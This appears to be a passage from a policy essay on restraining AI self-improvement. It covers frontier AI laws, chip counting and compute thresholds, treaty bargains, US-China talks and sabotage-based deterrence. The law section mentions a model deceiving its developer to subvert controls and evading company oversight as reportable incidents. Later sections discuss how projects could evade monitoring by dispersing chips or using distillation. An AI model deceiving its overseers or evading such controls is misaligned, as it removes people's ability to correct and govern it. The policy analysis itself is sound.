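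An evaluator who found that AI had taken over a company's research could publish the finding but couldn't make the company stop. Publication would still improve on an informal norm, because rivals and governments would have evidence instead of rumours. Falling costs increase the number of companies that need evaluators, though they don't make an evaluator's work inside any one company harder. A new developer with something to hide can also choose not to invite evaluators.

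### What the law reaches

California's frontier AI law has been legally binding since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover risks from using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Developers must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months.

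They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. So the law covers AI that a company uses only for its own research. But it doesn't require companies to get permission to automate that research, and each company writes its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is about eleven minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

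New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's model but requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours. These laws rely heavily on what companies report about themselves. An audit requirement, the subject of Illinois's SB 315, could help if auditors examine internal use as well as released products.

The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations and much larger penalties. Developers of models above the threshold must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, or $1.5 billion for the same company. However, these duties apply to models that a company places on the European market, and the Act exempts models used only for research and development before then. A developer that intends to sell a model should consider risks that arise while building it. But if a developer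 keeps its best model to itself and uses it to build the next one, the Act may not apply. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a dangerous model from the market, but this power doesn't cover models that were never placed on the market.

California's law therefore reveals more about self-improvement, while the European law has stronger penalties. Neither would do much about a start-up that trains a capable model below the thresholds. How soon this becomes possible depends on how well the thresholds continue to cover capable models as training gets cheaper.

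### Counting chips

Governments can control computing power more easily than research because computing power depends on physical hardware. A few companies make nearly all the advanced AI chips, and the most important manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city and are visible in satellite images. A government can therefore find out roughly how many chips exist and where large numbers of them are kept.

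A training threshold turns this count into a rule about AI. Suppose that a law requires a licence for any training run above 10²⁶ operations. A chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, used at 40% of its maximum speed, does 4 × 10¹⁴. The run would therefore need

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

This amounts to running about 29,000 chips for 100 days, which would cost about $210 million at $3 per chip-hour. The rule would therefore affect almost no businesses, universities or hobbyists.

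Counting chips shows whether someone could do such a run, but not whether they did. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training. Developers would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors would rerun small parts of the training to check those records. Inspectors would only need to examine a random sample of chips. If an illegal run used 10% of a country's chips, a sample of 44 would have a 99% chance of including at least one chip from that run. If it used 0.1%, they would need to sample about 4,600 for the same chance.

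If inspectors found a violation, the government could cut off the data centre's power or seize the chips. Either would be a much stronger response than a fine because it would stop the run.

The difficulty is that algorithmic efficiency keeps improving. The table shows how the number of operations falls for a model that needs exactly 10²⁶ today if efficiency improves threefold or sixfold a year. Both rates are among the lower published estimates.

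| Years from now | Operations needed at 3× a year | Chips for a 100-day run | Operations needed at 6× a year | Chips for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,600 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,800 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 130 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 120 | 1.3 × 10²² | 4 |

A licence requirement fixed at 10²⁶ would stop covering this model almost immediately. A model that needs ten times as much computation today would stay above the threshold for about two years at the slower rate. The law might still apply to more models every year, because the leading developers would keep training larger ones, but it would not cover other developers' models that had caught up with the dangerous ones of a few years earlier.

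Regulators could lower the threshold each year to match. The European Commission can change its threshold and can also apply the strictest duties to particular models below it. In California, a state department has to review the law's definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them. Lowering the threshold would keep the same abilities under control, but regulators would have to watch many more people. After five years at 3× a year, inspectors would have to look for clusters of 120 chips, and at 6× a year, clusters of four.

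A training threshold also misses some of the ways AI can improve AI. A developer can distil a large model into a small one, and only the large one may need a licence. A company can also run thousands of research agents on a model it has already trained, and it may not exceed any training limit until the agents have found a better method. To restrain self-improvement, a rule would have to cover how companies use chips after training, when research agents are hard to tell apart from customers' agents.

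A chip's location matters less than it seems to, because people in other countries can rent it. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November the United States tightened its rules on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy, because it was trying to build its own. He thought China was probably many years behind. If China succeeds, other countries will need its cooperation to count the world's chips.

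### Can states control AI as they control nuclear weapons?

Carl Shulman wrote about arms control and intelligence explosions in a 2009 conference paper. Two years later, Shulman and Armstrong compared AI treaties with nuclear ones and argued that states had more to gain from controlling AI. Existing nuclear powers can still deter a new one, so it is not an overwhelming threat to them, but a state that starts an intelligence explosion puts everyone at risk, either from an accident or from that state's military dominance.

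They also thought an AI treaty would be harder to enforce than a nuclear one. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and specialised equipment, but they thought AI research needed only skilled people and computers. Inspectors would have to monitor scientists and computers throughout each country. A state that violates a nuclear treaty can be sanctioned afterwards, but a state that secretly achieved an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to ignore sanctions.

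Frontier AI has turned out to be easier to monitor than expected, because it needs tens of thousands of chips in large buildings. But if efficiency keeps improving, AI projects could need fewer chips and become as hard to monitor as they were in 2011. Inspectors would also have less time to find secret projects if AI started to improve faster. If they had a 20% chance of finding a given project each month, they would have a 93% chance of finding a year-long project before it finished, but only a 36% chance of finding a two-month project.

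Shulman and Armstrong suggested that if early AI systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those powers could use them to enforce safety rules and slow later development. This would be a milder version of Yudkowsky's guardian, controlled by governments, so it raises the same worry about who could overrule them. Rendall and colleagues mention a less alarming possibility, in which AI helps monitor compliance and perhaps lets countries make promises they can't later break. Either way, both sides would have to trust a monitoring system that at least one of them helped build.

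### Paying the laggard in technology

A treaty also has to give the country that is behind a reason to stop trying to catch up. In a preliminary draft, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) modelled a bargain like the one in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States without nuclear weapons promised not to develop them and received help with civilian nuclear technology in return. In the AI version, the lagging country stays out of the most dangerous research and the leader shares some of its other discoveries.

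Sharing technology with the laggard works better than paying it, because the laggard stays close enough to start racing again if the sharing stops, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its word. A laggard that has received a single large payment can take the money and race anyway. If the leader pays in instalments, it will eventually be so far ahead that the laggard can no longer threaten to race, and the leader can stop paying. The laggard can foresee this and won't accept the deal.

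Whether a leader and a laggard in AI can reach a deal depends partly on how far apart they are. If near-term AI advances bring only small benefits, the leader can persuade the laggard to stay out of the race when the laggard is far enough behind. If those advances bring larger benefits and the prize for being first is also large, the leader will offer a deal only when the laggard is fairly close. In some cases, then, the gap must be neither too large nor too small. If the United States tries to keep China as far behind as possible, it could end up with no reason to offer a bargain, and China could have no reason to trust one.

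Stafford and Trager found that such bargains can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly. They are optimistic partly because a leader who wants to hide a discovery may have to give up selling products based on it. They suggested that the leader could hand over all research up to a certain date, or disclose agreed milestones on a schedule. Sharing also saves the laggard from repeating the leader's experiments and mistakes.

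The nuclear precedent is encouraging. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and nine have done so, although alliances are also part of the explanation. However, critics worry that civilian assistance has helped spread weapons technology. This problem is probably worse with AI, because a better training method for a medical model may also improve other kinds of model. The leader would need to find discoveries to share that are valuable enough to keep the laggard out of the race but don't help it build self-improving AI. Safety methods and finished products are plausible candidates. Cheaper training also makes the bargain harder, because the leader would have to make it with more countries.

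### A draft treaty with inspectors

In 2025 MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft agreement with much stricter terms. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Its members would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and keep it where inspectors could check its use. If a violator ignored other pressure, members could act to stop a dangerous project.

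These limits are low because MIRI wanted a safety margin against cheating and new discoveries. Sixteen chips like those in the earlier example would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a hidden cluster just below the registration limit would be of little use today. But after four years of threefold improvements a year, it could match that run in 22 days.

The draft therefore also restricts research that could bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify, which would include work on much more efficient training. These restrictions can keep a limit on computation useful for longer, but inspectors can't count ideas as they can chips, so they would have to rely on laws, interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Twenty researchers with a few legal chips might be able to break this part of the agreement without leaving any physical evidence.

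MIRI's team thought the agreement would work technically if governments adopted it immediately, but acknowledged that AI advances could undermine it and that the political will did not yet exist.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China, the two governments most important to any such treaty, have started to talk. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed to hold what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Berkowitz (2026) reported would meet by November in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

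Bessent described its purpose before Trump met Xi Jinping again that month. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two sides would share testing methods and create a direct way to alert each other to serious AI incidents. Both would be useful in a later treaty, because governments can't agree on a limit for dangerous abilities unless they measure them in similar ways, and a quick warning could stop one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack.

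After the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet Global Times, reports Xi as saying more generally that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control.

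So far this is an informal norm between two heads of state. As publicly described, it has no inspectors or penalties, and it concerns military decisions rather than AI research. A company could automate its whole research department without breaking the norm. Trump has also said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, which seems to rule out a treaty like MIRI's.

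Chip controls also cause friction. The United States announced its new restrictions three days before the leaders met, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) notes that China's account of the meeting didn't mention AI chips. The controls give the United States some influence over how much computing power China has, but they may also make China less willing to let anyone measure it. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

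### Restraint by threatened sabotage

Countries that won't accept inspections might still restrain each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state bids for AI dominance, its rivals will stop it. They could start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, then attack power stations and cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres. A state that expects this response has little to gain by trying.

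Hendrycks and his co-authors thought that states were already in roughly this situation, because AI projects are easy to sabotage and hard to protect. To make it more stable, they proposed that governments explain in advance what they would attack and in what order, build data centres away from cities, and perhaps accept some inspections. This kind of deterrence needs less trust than a treaty, and states could respond before an intelligence explosion made the violator too powerful to punish.

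The name suggests a comparison with mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers don't attack because they expect retaliation. But a nuclear attack is obvious and retaliation comes after it, whereas a country that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival's project succeeds, based on what its spies can find out. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argued that governments may misjudge how close a rival is, especially if it makes progress with fewer chips than they expect.

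False alarms are also more dangerous under a policy of sabotage than under a treaty, because they lead to an attack on a nuclear power's territory instead of an inspection. If a country watches 20 large foreign projects and has a 2% chance each year of wrongly concluding that any given one is about to produce superintelligence, it has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm a year (1 − 0.98²⁰).

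Starting with covert sabotage reduces that danger but creates others. A developer may blame a spoiled training run on an ordinary bug, so the attack delays the project without deterring anyone. Rendall and colleagues warn that secret cyberattacks could also lead a country to enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already compromised its systems.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think carefully designed deterrence might be an alternative to racing, but they consider preventive war especially likely if a country can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate its rivals. A threat to destroy any successful project would not make that promise more believable.

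Falling costs weaken this restraint quickly. A saboteur can find and disable one enormous data centre, but a project spread over fifty ordinary ones is a much harder target. A project that needed only 120 chips would fit in a small building. The threat of sabotage encourages developers to hide and disperse their chips, and it might encourage a government to move early, before its rivals are ready to respond. Deterrence would work best for a few years while frontier projects are still large, which is also when inspections would be easiest.

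### The case against strict controls

Enforcing any of the stronger proposals would give governments new powers over science. Shulman and Armstrong thought an agreement could be highly beneficial but described the necessary monitoring as incredibly intrusive. Researchers might need permission to publish a better algorithm, and police might eventually have to search somebody's office for a handful of chips.

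Supporters can answer that controls on today's frontier would affect a small number of data centres, mostly owned by companies that already keep detailed records. With chips that report only how they are used, inspectors wouldn't need to read customers' conversations. This answer is good for now, but it gets weaker as the threshold falls. Restrictions on research make the threshold last longer, but only by interfering more with what people can study and publish.

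Controls could also concentrate power. The officials who decide which training runs may go ahead could favour their own country's companies or keep the best AI for themselves. A coalition led by the United States and China would have enormous influence over countries with no say in its rules. Supporters reply that an uncontrolled race could leave power with one company or government, which they consider worse than sharing it among several that can inspect each other. That argument is stronger for a cap that applies to everyone than for a licence that lets a few approved developers continue. A central agency that does the dangerous research itself becomes the monopoly critics fear.

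Delaying AGI would also lead to more deaths if AGI would cure diseases. If it would prevent 20 million deaths a year, a ten-year delay would mean 200 million more deaths, or 2.5% of a population of eight billion. For people who count only deaths among those now alive, and count them all equally, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 2.5 percentage points. People who also care about future generations would accept the delay for a smaller reduction in risk. So would people who think ordinary AI could prevent most of the same deaths, because a halt to frontier training wouldn't stop doctors and scientists from using existing models.

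This calculation supports a halt for people who expect it to reduce a large risk, but it doesn't support controls that delay the benefits without making AI safer. A ten-year halt could lead to the 200 million deaths without reducing the danger if nobody worked on safety during it, or if it ended with one country secretly racing ahead.

Finally, critics point to people outside the agreement. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it before testing a bomb. If the first self-improving AI decides the outcome, one outsider could be enough to defeat the agreement. The reply is that outsiders need chips, which members can refuse to sell them. Suppose the outsiders have 1% as much computing power as the leading developer had when the agreement began. If efficiency improves threefold a year, after 4.2 years they could match that developer's largest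 training run in the time it originally took. If members stopped publishing their best methods and the outsiders improved only 1.5-fold a year, reaching that point would take more than eleven years.
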